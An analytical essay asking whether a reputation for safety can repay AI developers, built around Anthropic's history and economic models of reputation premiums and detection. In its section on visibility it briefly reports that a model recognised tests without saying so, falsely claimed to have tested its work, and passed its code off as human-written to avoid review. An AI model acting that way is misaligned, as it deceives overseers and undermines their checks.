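# Can a reputation for reliability repay AI developers for the cost of safety?

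## What does it mean for a reputation for care to compound?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them to individuals and businesses. A developer can take precautions, such as testing a model for longer before releasing it, blocking some uses, guarding the model against theft, or deciding not to build a product at all. The *safety cost* is the capability, time or revenue that the developer gives up by taking these precautions. People who work on AI safety often call it the alignment tax. A *careful developer* is one that bears a higher safety cost than its rivals, whatever it says about itself.

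A careful developer seems to be at a disadvantage, but its *reputation*, meaning what buyers expect of its future conduct based on its past, might offset this. If buyers prefer a developer they trust, the revenue they bring may repay some of the cost of safety. If the developer then spends that money on better models, which attract more buyers, the repayment might grow from year to year. This claim is much stronger than the claim that trust is good for business. Many of the people who have made it publicly work at Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it being true.

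### How the cost can grow

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described the costs of safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that wants a safe system has to spend money and time on curating data, testing, studying the likely social effects and sometimes researching guarantees of safety. Some precautions make the product worse at its job, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. Others mean turning down business, such as a kind of facial recognition that might undermine civil liberties. They warned that the company may never recoup all this through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

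The losses from delay compound. The first company to release a technology can patent it or keep it secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. A developer that arrives later makes fewer sales, so it has less revenue to reinvest in computing power, staff and better models. Its next model is then weaker than it would have been, and it sells less again. Askell and colleagues added that if AI development becomes extremely rapid, the gaps between companies will probably widen over time.

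Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late arrivals can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

The best-known case is the first version of Claude. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Anthropic finished training it in the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 people, and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo wrote that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at roughly six months and said that it had "real commercial consequences" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker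 Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

It did not start a downward spiral, though. By March 2024 Anthropic had released what was, by some measures, the most capable publicly available model. Investors had by then put more than $7 billion into the company, which probably explains much of this, because outside money can replace the revenue that a cautious developer forgoes. A single company with unusually patient investors is weak evidence that others could do the same.

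Safety still has a cost. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026 to sell shares, runs to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported.

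### The same loop in reverse

In the hopeful account, a reputation for care begins with precautions. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, runs separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and employs people to attack its own systems. If these measures work, customers see fewer cases of someone tricking the model into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. Some of the benefit to reputation is already lost at this step, because customers can't see the effect of a precaution against a disaster that has never happened.

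Fewer visible failures should then produce trust. This takes repetition: a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has a reason to protect its name, and they have time to learn what it is like. (Economists have worked out formally when that reason is strong enough to hold a seller to good conduct.)

For a reputation for care to compound, trust has to lead to contracts. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. This is close to the link the theory predicts, but it is one executive's account, and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic.

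Revenue from contracts pays for more capable models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold each year, while the amount developers are willing to spend rises about tenfold. He argued that, at any moment, the developer that spends more gets the better model. A developer with flat revenue therefore falls behind unless it has outside funding. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and has committed to spending nearly $900 billion more. The Indian Express puts those commitments lower, at up to $807 billion, some of it conditional.

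Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, noted that the company had already raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Sums this large come from investors rather than from the current year's sales, so a good reputation among customers may work mostly through investors, who lend or buy shares because they expect the contracts to keep coming. This makes the compounding faster, because the money arrives before the sales do, but also more fragile, because investors can change their minds before any customer leaves.

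In the last step of the loop, a richer developer can afford more safety work as well as a better model. Amodei told CIO Dive that about 8% of Anthropic's staff were working directly on security in June 2024. For about four years, the company also paid a team to study the inner workings of its models, although he says the research had no commercial value. But once customers have paid, nothing in the loop stops a developer's managers from spending all the money on capability. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models come to build their own successors.

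### A premium that stays put and one that grows

A *reputation premium* is the extra price or sales that a trusted seller earns over an otherwise equal one. This premium can exist without compounding. Compounding requires *increasing returns*, a process in which each gain makes the next one easier.

Suppose a rival sells 100 units every year, and a careful developer with a fixed premium of 5% sells 105. Now suppose that reinvesting the extra revenue raises the careful developer's sales by a further 5% each year. In the opposite case, the cost of safety reduces its sales by 5% each year.

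| Year | Rival | Fixed 5% premium | Premium that compounds | Safety cost that compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 105 | 95 |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 105 | 128 | 77 |
| 10 | 100 | 105 | 163 | 60 |

Over ten years the fixed premium brings in 50 extra units and the compounding one about 321. If precautions cost the equivalent of 8 units a year, the developer with the fixed premium loses 3 units every year it stays careful. The developer with the compounding premium also loses 3 in the first year, but recovers the shortfall by the end of the third. If both processes run at once, at 5% each, they nearly cancel out, so sales in year ten come to 97.5.

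The numbers are invented, and no real advantage grows at a steady rate forever, because the market runs out of customers. A growing market can also look like increasing returns. If the careful developer and its rival both double their sales, the careful one's lead doubles from 5 units to 10, but it still sells only 5% more. According to The Indian Express's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it was a year earlier, but growth like that isn't evidence of compounding trust unless it is compared with rivals' growth.

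### Three things a buyer can mean by "safe"

A good deal of the disagreement about whether safety sells seems to come from the word itself. Buyers can have any of these in mind:

- *Reliability*, which is how consistently a product does what the customer expects in ordinary use. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, put it to Kahn as a yes-or-no question of whether the model does what the customer asked.
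- Data security and legal compliance. The customer wants its information to stay private and wants no trouble with its regulator. Salesforce's finance and health care clients were probably thinking of something like this.
- Catastrophic-risk precautions, meaning measures against rare, very large harms, including harm from AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep a new class of model, called Mythos, from general release because of what it might do in cyber warfare belongs here.

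With the first two, the buyer suffers when things go wrong and so has a reason to pay for care. With catastrophic risks, most of the victims would have had no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues illustrated the problem with a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who might pay for better ones, but also pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. The researchers expected companies to spend too little on protecting third parties like these.

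Amodei's answer, as summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), is that enterprises want models that people can easily control and understand, and that the world also needs such models to avoid disaster. This overlap is plausible for some techniques. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully should help a bank and also make the model less likely to pursue goals of its own. The overlap is much less plausible for a decision to hold back a finished model, which only makes customers wait.

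### Who has made the claim

Askell and colleagues took this argument from the law and economics of product safety, a literature that goes back to the 1970s. If customers know how safe a product is, or find out when it causes harm, those who care about safety will refuse to buy a dangerous version or will pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. A company that looks far enough ahead will then invest in safety for profit alone.

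They thought several things would weaken this incentive in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software, and waiting for accidents to reveal it does not help if the first serious accident is irreversible. Developers may not know how risky their own systems are. Much of the harm would fall on third parties. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has reason to give the largest disasters too little weight. Finally, a sudden leap in capability could give one developer such a large advantage that customers' opinions stopped mattering to it.

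Competition also matters, because when one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues called this a race to the bottom. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom everywhere. They thought the most likely explanation was that a combination of regulation, liability and market forces, with reputation as only one part, makes those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

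By 2024 people at Anthropic were making a bolder claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that the company would "show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Amodei was more guarded that June. CIO Dive quoted him as saying of the effort to make models safe, secure and reliable, "we don’t see that as being in conflict with having the best model". This leaves open whether safety earns anything. By the end of 2025 he was telling Kahn about "synergies" between safety research and what enterprises buy.

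His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave the most useful version in a 2026 talk at Stanford (McDowell 2026). She said that businesses are averse to risk and don't want unsafe models, so safety and revenue were "100% in alignment" until recently. Now, she said, models improve so fast that there is a tension over timing. Customers wanted Mythos, and she found it uncomfortable that Anthropic had to tell them it needed longer to make the model safer to use. An executive with shares to sell has little reason to volunteer this tension, so her admission deserves more weight than the slogans.

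Anthropic has also talked of a "race to the top", which people easily confuse with the reputation loop. In this race, one developer makes a public commitment and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. Anthropic adopted a policy of not releasing models above certain capability levels until it had developed strong enough safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later introduced similar policies. If this works, every developer becomes more careful, but the first mover stands out less, so any premium it earned for being different should shrink. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in Perrigo's profile that such voluntary processes could easily give way to the profit motive.

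### The case that buyers pay for capability

Sceptics can accept nearly everything above about reliability and still think that precautions put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In their view, customers buy the model that does the job best at a tolerable price, and time or money that a developer spends on preventing rare disasters is not spent on making its model better or cheaper.

Kahn's article supports them more than its headline does. He credits Anthropic's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big companies, but he also writes that enterprise customers chose Claude largely because it did better than its rivals at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office work because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Kahn thought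 price could become Anthropic's weak point if the performance gap narrowed, since rival models were considerably cheaper. A narrower gap would matter less if customers chose Claude mainly because they trusted Anthropic.

Amodei has described the market in similar terms. Talking to Perrigo about the withheld Claude, he compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. He said that AI companies profit from taking risks and suffer for being responsible. He wanted to change this, which suggests that in 2024 he did not think the reputation loop was yet strong enough to do so on its own.

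### What has to hold for the loop to run

Because the loop is a chain, one broken link is enough to stop it. Five conditions have to hold together:

1. Buyers care about the kind of safety in question. Caring about reliability does not count if the precaution is against a catastrophe.
2. They can observe it, or can rely on someone who does. Otherwise a developer that only talks about care earns the same trust at lower cost.
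3. They act on what they see. A purchasing manager may admire one developer and still sign with the cheaper one.
4. They stay. A customer that moves to whichever model leads the rankings this month gives a developer sales but no lasting advantage.
5. The revenue turns into capability that rivals cannot match. This is less automatic than it sounds: The Business Times reported that an extra $5 billion of computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 reduced the revenue that Anthropic earned per dollar of computing capacity. If everyone can raise money for chips, a few percent more in sales may buy very little lead.

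## When does economic theory say that a reputation for quality pays?

Economists who study reputation usually start with a seller that cares only about money, and ask what would stop it from cheating. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that no court would enforce a promise of quality and that managers did not value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers can check before paying only that a product meets some minimum quality. Afterwards they learn its true quality and tell every other buyer, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all its customers.

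Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers is not enough to sustain high quality. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, and a seller that only covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. It makes the most money if it charges the high-quality price once, delivers minimum quality and quits. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for minimum quality, so nobody supplies anything better. High quality survives only if buyers pay more than it costs to produce, a premium that Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money".

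### The smallest premium that keeps a seller honest

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, reduced the condition to a line of algebra. Let cH be the cost of producing one unit at high quality, cL the cost at low quality, p the price and r the interest rate per period. For an AI developer, cH − cL is the safety cost per unit sold. A seller that cuts quality once saves cH − cL. It then gives up a profit of p − cH in every later period, and an income of that size is worth (p − cH)/r today. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

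(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL, which rearranges to p ≥ cH + r(cH − cL).

Suppose careful production costs 100, careless production costs 90 and the interest rate is 20% a year. For careful production to pay, the price has to be at least 102. A premium of 2 a year for ever is worth 10 today, which is what the seller would save by cheating.

Klein and Leffler noted that the premium is smaller for things people buy often, because less interest builds up between purchases. Frequent purchase describes AI developers' business fairly well, since many of their customers pay monthly or by usage. But Klein and Leffler also assumed that every buyer finds out at once when a seller cuts quality, which is much less realistic for AI.

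### When buyers seldom find out

The *detection probability*, q, is the chance that buyers notice in a given period that a seller has cut quality. A simple derivation, for illustration, shows what it does to the premium. A seller that cuts quality now loses its future profits only with probability q, so the condition becomes q(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL. The premium has to be at least

r(cH − cL)/q.

In *Reputational Economies of Scale*, Klerman (2018) derived the same formula for goods whose low-quality version costs nothing to make. Shapiro similarly suggested using a higher interest rate to analyze features that are hard to detect, such as safety features.

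With the costs above, the premium is still 2 if buyers always notice. It rises to 40 if q is 0.05, so that careless conduct comes to light once in 20 years on average. If q is 0.01, the premium is 200 and the price has to be 300, three times the cost of careful production. Few buyers would pay that. Klein and Leffler recognized that the premium can exceed what the extra quality is worth to the buyer, in which case the market supplies only the minimum quality.

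The formula also gives the largest safety cost that a reputation can make worth paying. Suppose buyers will pay at most 10 above the cost of careful production. A seller then gains from spending up to 50 per unit on safety if buyers always notice carelessness, but only up to 2.5 if they notice it one year in 20, and 0.5 if they notice it one year in 100.

Reputation therefore gives developers less reason to take precautions against rare failures. A bank that runs thousands of documents through a model every day will probably find out within weeks if its accuracy drops, so for reliability q may be close to 1. But customers could go for years without learning that a developer had skimped on testing for dangerous behaviour, and the formula depends on when they learn this, however bad the eventual disaster. Faster learning would not fully solve the problem. *Consumer Information, Product Quality,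 and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) found that sellers that choose their quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed, because buyers reward high quality only after a delay.

The calculation so far assumes that only careless sellers have failures. Klerman pointed out that this is unrealistic, because investment in quality makes a bad product less likely but not impossible. Suppose a careful developer has a visible failure in 3% of years and a careless one in 5%, and customers leave for good after any failure. Precautions then reduce the yearly chance of losing all customers by only two percentage points. The careful developer's future profits are also worth less, since it may lose them anyway. The smallest premium becomes (0.2 + 0.03) × 10/0.02, or 115, compared with 40 if a careful developer never failed.

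### What else moves the required premium

Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers can trust a firm with rising sales at a lower price, because it has more future profit to protect relative to what it could save by cheating today. This favours AI developers, whose revenue has been growing very fast.

The premium needed to keep a seller honest is higher if the market might end. If buyers know the last date on which a seller will trade, no premium is large enough. The seller will cheat on that date, so buyers won't trust it then. That leaves it no reason to be honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler thought that premiums could still work if nobody knew the date. A developer is in roughly this position if its managers expect a sudden leap in capability to make customers unimportant but can't say when.

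The table extends the earlier example. It replaces r in the formula with (r − g)/(1 + g) when there is growth at rate g, and with (r + h)/(1 − h) when there is a yearly chance h that the market ends.

| Smallest premium on a cost of 100 | q = 1 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sales | 2 | 40 | 200 |
| Sales grow 10% a year for ever | 0.9 | 18 | 91 |
| 10% chance each year that the market ends | 3.3 | 67 | 333 |

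The second row is too optimistic because it assumes that the market grows forever. Even in that row, rare detection affects the premium far more than growth does.

Klein and Leffler's theory also requires a limit on how much a cheating seller can sell before its customers leave. They calculated that at an interest rate of 5%, the premium deters cheating unless cheating lets a firm increase its output by more than 20 times. They expected reputation to fail for money because it costs almost nothing to print. Software is nearly as cheap to copy, but each answer from an AI model uses computing power. Developers cannot quickly multiply their stock of chips, so they fit this part of the theory better than most software companies do.

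Investments that a seller can't recover also help, because the seller loses their value if customers leave. Klein and Leffler included machines that are hard to resell and long contracts with suppliers. Training a model is this kind of investment, and the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has committed to future computing may be too. But while chips are scarce, a developer that lost its customers could probably rent its spare capacity to a rival. Careless developers also sign computing contracts, so these contracts give every developer that signs them something to lose but don't help buyers tell careful developers from careless ones.

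In these models, no firm cheats once the price is high enough. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) adds random jumps in costs, and some firms with good reputations then cheat. An AI developer might be tempted in the same way if a rival released a much better model and each week of testing suddenly became more expensive.

### Why the premium does not compound by itself

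Shapiro showed that when a careful seller charges more than its costs, the extra may only repay what it lost while building its reputation. A newcomer has no reputation, so buyers will pay it only 90 even if it spends 100 on doing the job properly, and it loses 10 in its first year. After that it can charge 102 and earn 2 a year, which at an interest rate of 20% is worth exactly 10. Over its whole life, the seller therefore makes no more than an ordinary return.

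The same holds when buyers are slow to notice quality. If buyers have a 5% chance each year of recognising a careful newcomer, the newcomer loses 10 a year for an average of 20 years before it can charge 140. The premium of 40 is just enough to repay those losses, but few companies have investors who would wait that long.

Some of Shapiro's conclusions do not fit easily with the idea of compounding. A good reputation need not give its owner any power over prices or keep new competitors out. Leaving reputation off the list of a firm's assets would also overstate how profitable the firm was. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), he wrote that the premium prevents sellers from cutting quality and compensates them for what they invested in their reputation, but neither function makes the next gain easier.

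His argument relies on new firms entering until no surplus remains. That doesn't describe the market for the most capable AI models well, because few new companies can raise the money to enter it. An established developer may therefore keep more than the cost of building its reputation. But that surplus would come from the barrier to entry, so a careless established developer would earn it too.

Shapiro also found that a minimum quality standard lowers the premium paid by buyers who want more than the minimum. In the earlier example, if a rule raised the cost of the worst legal product from 90 to 95, cheating would save only 5, and the premium at a detection probability of 5% would fall from 40 to 20. Such regulation would help a careful developer charge a price high enough for buyers to trust it, though it would also narrow the difference between the developer and its rivals.

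### How a good record can attract more customers and more care

Fishman and Rob (2005), in *Is Bigger Better?*, built a model in which trust in a firm does lead to more trust. In each period, a firm decides how much to invest in quality. Investing more raises the chance that everything it sells in that period is good, but can't guarantee it. Some of its customers then tell a newcomer which firm they used and how long it has had a good record. Newcomers who hear of a long enough record buy from that firm, and the others choose a firm at random.

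Suppose 80% of customers pass on a recommendation, and one unit of customers picks a firm at random each period. Once the firm's record is long enough, its customer base grows from 1 to 1.8, then to 2.4 and 3.0, and eventually levels off at 5. If it has a bad period, it loses all the customers who came by recommendation and has to rebuild its record from the beginning.

A firm with more customers has more to lose from a bad period, so it invests more in quality, which makes another good period more likely. Buyers also expect better quality from a firm with a longer record, so it can charge more. Reputation therefore brings increasing returns, but only up to a limit, because in the example growth stops at five times the starting size. Evidence from the auction site eBay suggests that bad periods reinforce themselves too. Cabral and Hortacsu found in 2004 that a seller's growth dropped significantly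 after its first negative rating, and that further negative ratings then arrived about twice as often.

The economic model treats investment as a fixed cost that improves every unit. This assumption suits AI developers very well, because much safety work fits it. A developer pays once to train an AI model to behave well, and all of its customers benefit, so the cost per customer falls as their number grows. Other assumptions are less realistic. A company that has built its software around one AI model is unlikely to leave after a single bad month, and it may be buying from several developers anyway. More importantly, customers can recommend only what they have experienced. A law firm can tell another that an AI model reads contracts accurately, but it has no experience of the developer's precautions against catastrophic risk to report.

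Fishman and Rob's model also has an outcome in which no firm invests. If buyers believe that every firm is equally careless, a good record wins no customers, so firms have no reason to invest. A careful developer's record can therefore win customers only if buyers already expect some developers to be more careful than others.

Size could help in another way, although economists disagree. In the basic model, a seller with twice the sales has twice as much to lose if buyers catch it cheating, but it also saves twice as much by cheating, so size makes no difference. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, concluded that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Klerman objected that more sales also make cheating harder to hide. If each customer has a 1% chance per year of exposing a seller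 that cuts corners, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with ten customers and 63% with a hundred. In the running example, the smallest premium falls from 200 with one customer to 21 with ten and about 3 with a hundred. The larger seller can undercut smaller ones and still have a reason to be honest, and in Klerman's model it eventually forces them out.

I find no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but it only works if each customer has a separate chance of discovering the problem.

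That may be true of leaked data or wrong answers, because customers use a model in different ways. But weak security around the model's own files is a single flaw inside the company, so a hundred customers are hardly more likely to spot it than one.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models quality as something that lasts and depends on a firm's investment over time. The firm's reputation is the market's belief about that quality. In the model, the firm's incentive to keep investing depends on what kind of news reaches buyers.

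If buyers learn about quality only from breakthroughs, which are successes that only a high-quality firm can produce, a firm's incentive to invest in quality falls as its reputation rises. This is because a breakthrough greatly improves the reputation of a firm that buyers doubt but barely changes that of a firm they already admire. A firm therefore invests while buyers doubt it, stops once it has convinced them, and starts again when its reputation has fallen far enough to make investment worthwhile.

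If buyers learn only from breakdowns, which are failures that only a low-quality firm suffers, the incentive to invest in quality instead grows with a firm's reputation. A firm with a good reputation keeps investing because it has the most to lose, while a firm with a very bad one stops because it has almost nothing left to lose. Two firms that began alike can end up with very different reputations because one of them had an early failure.

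An AI developer probably earns its reputation for capability mostly through breakthroughs, such as a new model that does something no earlier one could, and its reputation for safety mostly by avoiding breakdowns. If so, the developer that buyers already trust has the strongest reason to keep paying for safety, as the hopeful account requires. More worryingly, the result also implies that a developer that has had a serious accident may decide that care is no longer worth the money, while still building powerful models.

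The assumption that quality lasts is only partly right for AI. Trained staff, testing tools and security habits carry over from one model to the next, but a new model can have faults that the previous one lacked. Careful developers can also have failures, which makes a developer's record a less reliable guide to how careful it is.

*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (2022), a later paper by the same economists, adds the possibility of going out of business. In its model, buyers learn about a firm's quality from breakthroughs, and a firm that produces none loses revenue and eventually closes. The firm's investment in quality rises for a while after its last breakthrough, then declines. A developer that is falling behind might therefore cut spending on quality well before it leaves the market.

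### Why a reputation for care can fade

Buyers may also be unsure what kind of seller they are dealing with. In the standard model, a seller either always takes care, whatever the cost, or takes care only when doing so is profitable. Buyers see results, which depend partly on the seller's conduct and partly on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that in these conditions the second kind of seller cannot be mistaken for the first kind forever.

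However, a very good reputation protects its owner from blame. In the earlier example, a careful developer has visible failures in 3% of years and a careless one in 5%. If buyers are 99% sure that a developer is committed to care, a single failure lowers their confidence only to about 98.3%, because they think it was probably bad luck. With so small a penalty, a profit-seeking developer is tempted to save money on safety. But if it keeps doing so, it will fail more often, and buyers will gradually learn that it isn't committed to care.

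The proof covers what Cripps and colleagues called noncredible behaviour, which is conduct that the seller would not keep up if buyers knew its true motives. A developer that really is committed to care does not lose its reputation in this way, because the evidence eventually favours it. The result also should not be a problem for a profit-seeking developer whose premium is large enough to make care worthwhile. It matters most for precautions that a developer neither believes in nor finds profitable.

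The original proof also assumed that buyers come and go while the seller stays. That doesn't fit large companies that renew contracts with an AI developer year after year, although *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, examines lasting relationships. The model also assumes that the seller's nature never changes. A real developer can replace its managers or take on new shareholders, and buyers can then learn less from its earlier record about what it will do next.

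The theorem doesn't specify how long buyers will take to find out. If they observed only whether a developer had a visible failure each year, then at the rates above, buyers who started out 99% confident in a careless developer would take roughly 800 years on average to lose half that confidence. Evidence about everyday reliability arrives thousands of times faster, so a developer could lose an undeserved reputation for reliability within months but keep one for preventing catastrophes for as long as the company existed.

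## Which parts of a developer's safety can a customer see?

Reputation does little to reward care that buyers can't observe. Roughly from most to least visible, the kinds of care that an AI developer can take are:

| Kind of care | How a customer learns about it |
|---|---|
| Preventing errors and downtime | By using the model |
| Protecting customers' data | From a security certificate, in which an outside auditor vouches for the company's practices |
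| Refusing requests and limiting use | By running into the limits, if the developer announces them |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | From a report that the developer writes |
| Decisions in training or before release | Often not at all, unless the developer or its staff disclose them |

Certificates are useful partly because many large buyers require them before signing. Test reports require more trust. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic says in the card that it ran most of the tests itself and that outside evaluators ran some.

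Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and colleagues give clothes as an example of a search good, which people can inspect before they buy, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only by drinking it. They credit the third category, credence goods, to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A buyer cannot judge a credence quality even after using the product. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

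An AI model has qualities of all three kinds. A customer can compare prices before signing and will learn how accurate the model is by using it. But the customer may never learn whether the developer can stop a foreign government from stealing the model's files. Anthropic wrote in the system card that a determined, well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

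### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a customer has used a model n times without a failure. If each use has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

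If a system has been deployed n times without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 deployments without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million such deployments.

Customers can measure everyday errors well enough by checking outputs. A bank that checks 30,000 documents and finds no mistakes can be fairly sure the error rate is below 0.01%.

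Catastrophic risk is different because ordinary use doesn't test for it. Summarising a million contracts correctly doesn't show that a model would resist attempts to turn it into a weapon. The relevant tests are much rarer, such as the release of a more capable model or a serious attempt to steal one. If a developer has released 20 models without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance of one is still about 14% per release.

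A clean record also does little to separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose each release carries a 0.1% chance of disaster at a careful developer and a 1% chance at a careless one. After 20 releases, the careful developer has a 98% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has an 82% chance. A buyer who initially thought either kind equally likely would, after seeing a clean record, be only about 55% sure that the developer was careful.

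The 3/n rule also assumes that the customer would notice every failure. If customers notice only one in ten, 300 deployments with no observed failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, so a customer has to start counting again, at least in part, whenever the developer replaces the model.

Deliberate tests can create rare situations that ordinary use doesn't, but a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently at other times. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised at significant rates that it was being tested, and did not always mention this in its written reasoning.

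### Do the same habits produce reliability and caution?

A buyer could still treat a good record in ordinary use as indirect evidence of precautions it can't see, if the same methods and habits make a developer's models reliable and its precautions thorough. VentureBeat, a technology news site, makes this argument about Anthropic, saying that the tools the company uses to look for signs of deception inside a model also catch inconsistent behaviour. It supports the argument with sales figures and satisfied customers, but does not compare developers' precautions with how reliable their models are.

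Some faults matter for both reliability and safety. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5, it once claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A customer would call this unreliable, and a safety researcher would worry about the same dishonesty in a more powerful system. Resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, protects customers' data and also makes it harder for an attacker to take control of the model. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside company's test of this resistance.

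Comparing companies also provides some evidence. *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, graded seven developers on several kinds of safety. If an A counts as 4 and an F as 0, the grades for current harms have a correlation of about 0.94 with those for risk assessment (1 would be a perfect match). Their correlation with the grades for existential safety, meaning plans for controlling much more powerful AI, is only about 0.58. OpenAI had the best grade for current harms, a B, but an F for existential safety.

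These figures are weak evidence, because seven companies is a small sample and current harms are only a rough stand-in for reliability. Reviewers who think well of a company may also give it better grades in every category.

Other precautions make a product less reliable. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its attempts and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A customer who judged Anthropic's caution by Fable 5's score would therefore rate the company as less cautious because of its safeguards.

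A model that performs better can also be more dangerous. Fable 5 solved 80% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, compared with 69% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to be low for Fable 5, but higher than for any earlier model.

So a good record in ordinary use probably tells a buyer little about whether a developer restricts dangerous capabilities or guards its files.

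### Does the market reward only the safety it can see?

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 essay about Anthropic's plan to sell shares, argues that visible safety becomes "brand, then contracts, then valuation", while restraint in training earns nothing because nobody outside the company can see it. If that is right, a developer that wants to profit from its reputation should spend its safety budget on whatever customers notice. The essay relies partly on two cases from Anthropic's recent history.

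The first concerns a rating by SaferAI, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes as a France-based nonprofit that reviews AI companies' risk management. According to the essay, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, within a week of the company replacing some numerical thresholds in its safety policy with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Meanwhile, Anthropic's valuation soared, from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May 2026 alone. The essay concludes that nobody took the downgrade into account when valuing the company.

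SaferAI's own study makes the case look weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic 34%, the highest score of twelve companies. OpenAI came second with 33%, and the median was 18%. On a five-point scale 34% is 1.7, so the second cut probably restates this score. But in 2024 SaferAI had assessed everything the companies had published, including research, while in this study it assessed only their written safety frameworks. The drop from 1.9 to 1.7 therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic's safety had got worse.

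The October 2024 cut is better evidence because it came soon after the policy change. But an investor who used the later ratings to choose between developers would still have found Anthropic at the top. Its revenue was also growing very fast, which could have hidden any damage from a lower score. A rising valuation therefore can't prove that investors ignored the rating, though they may have.

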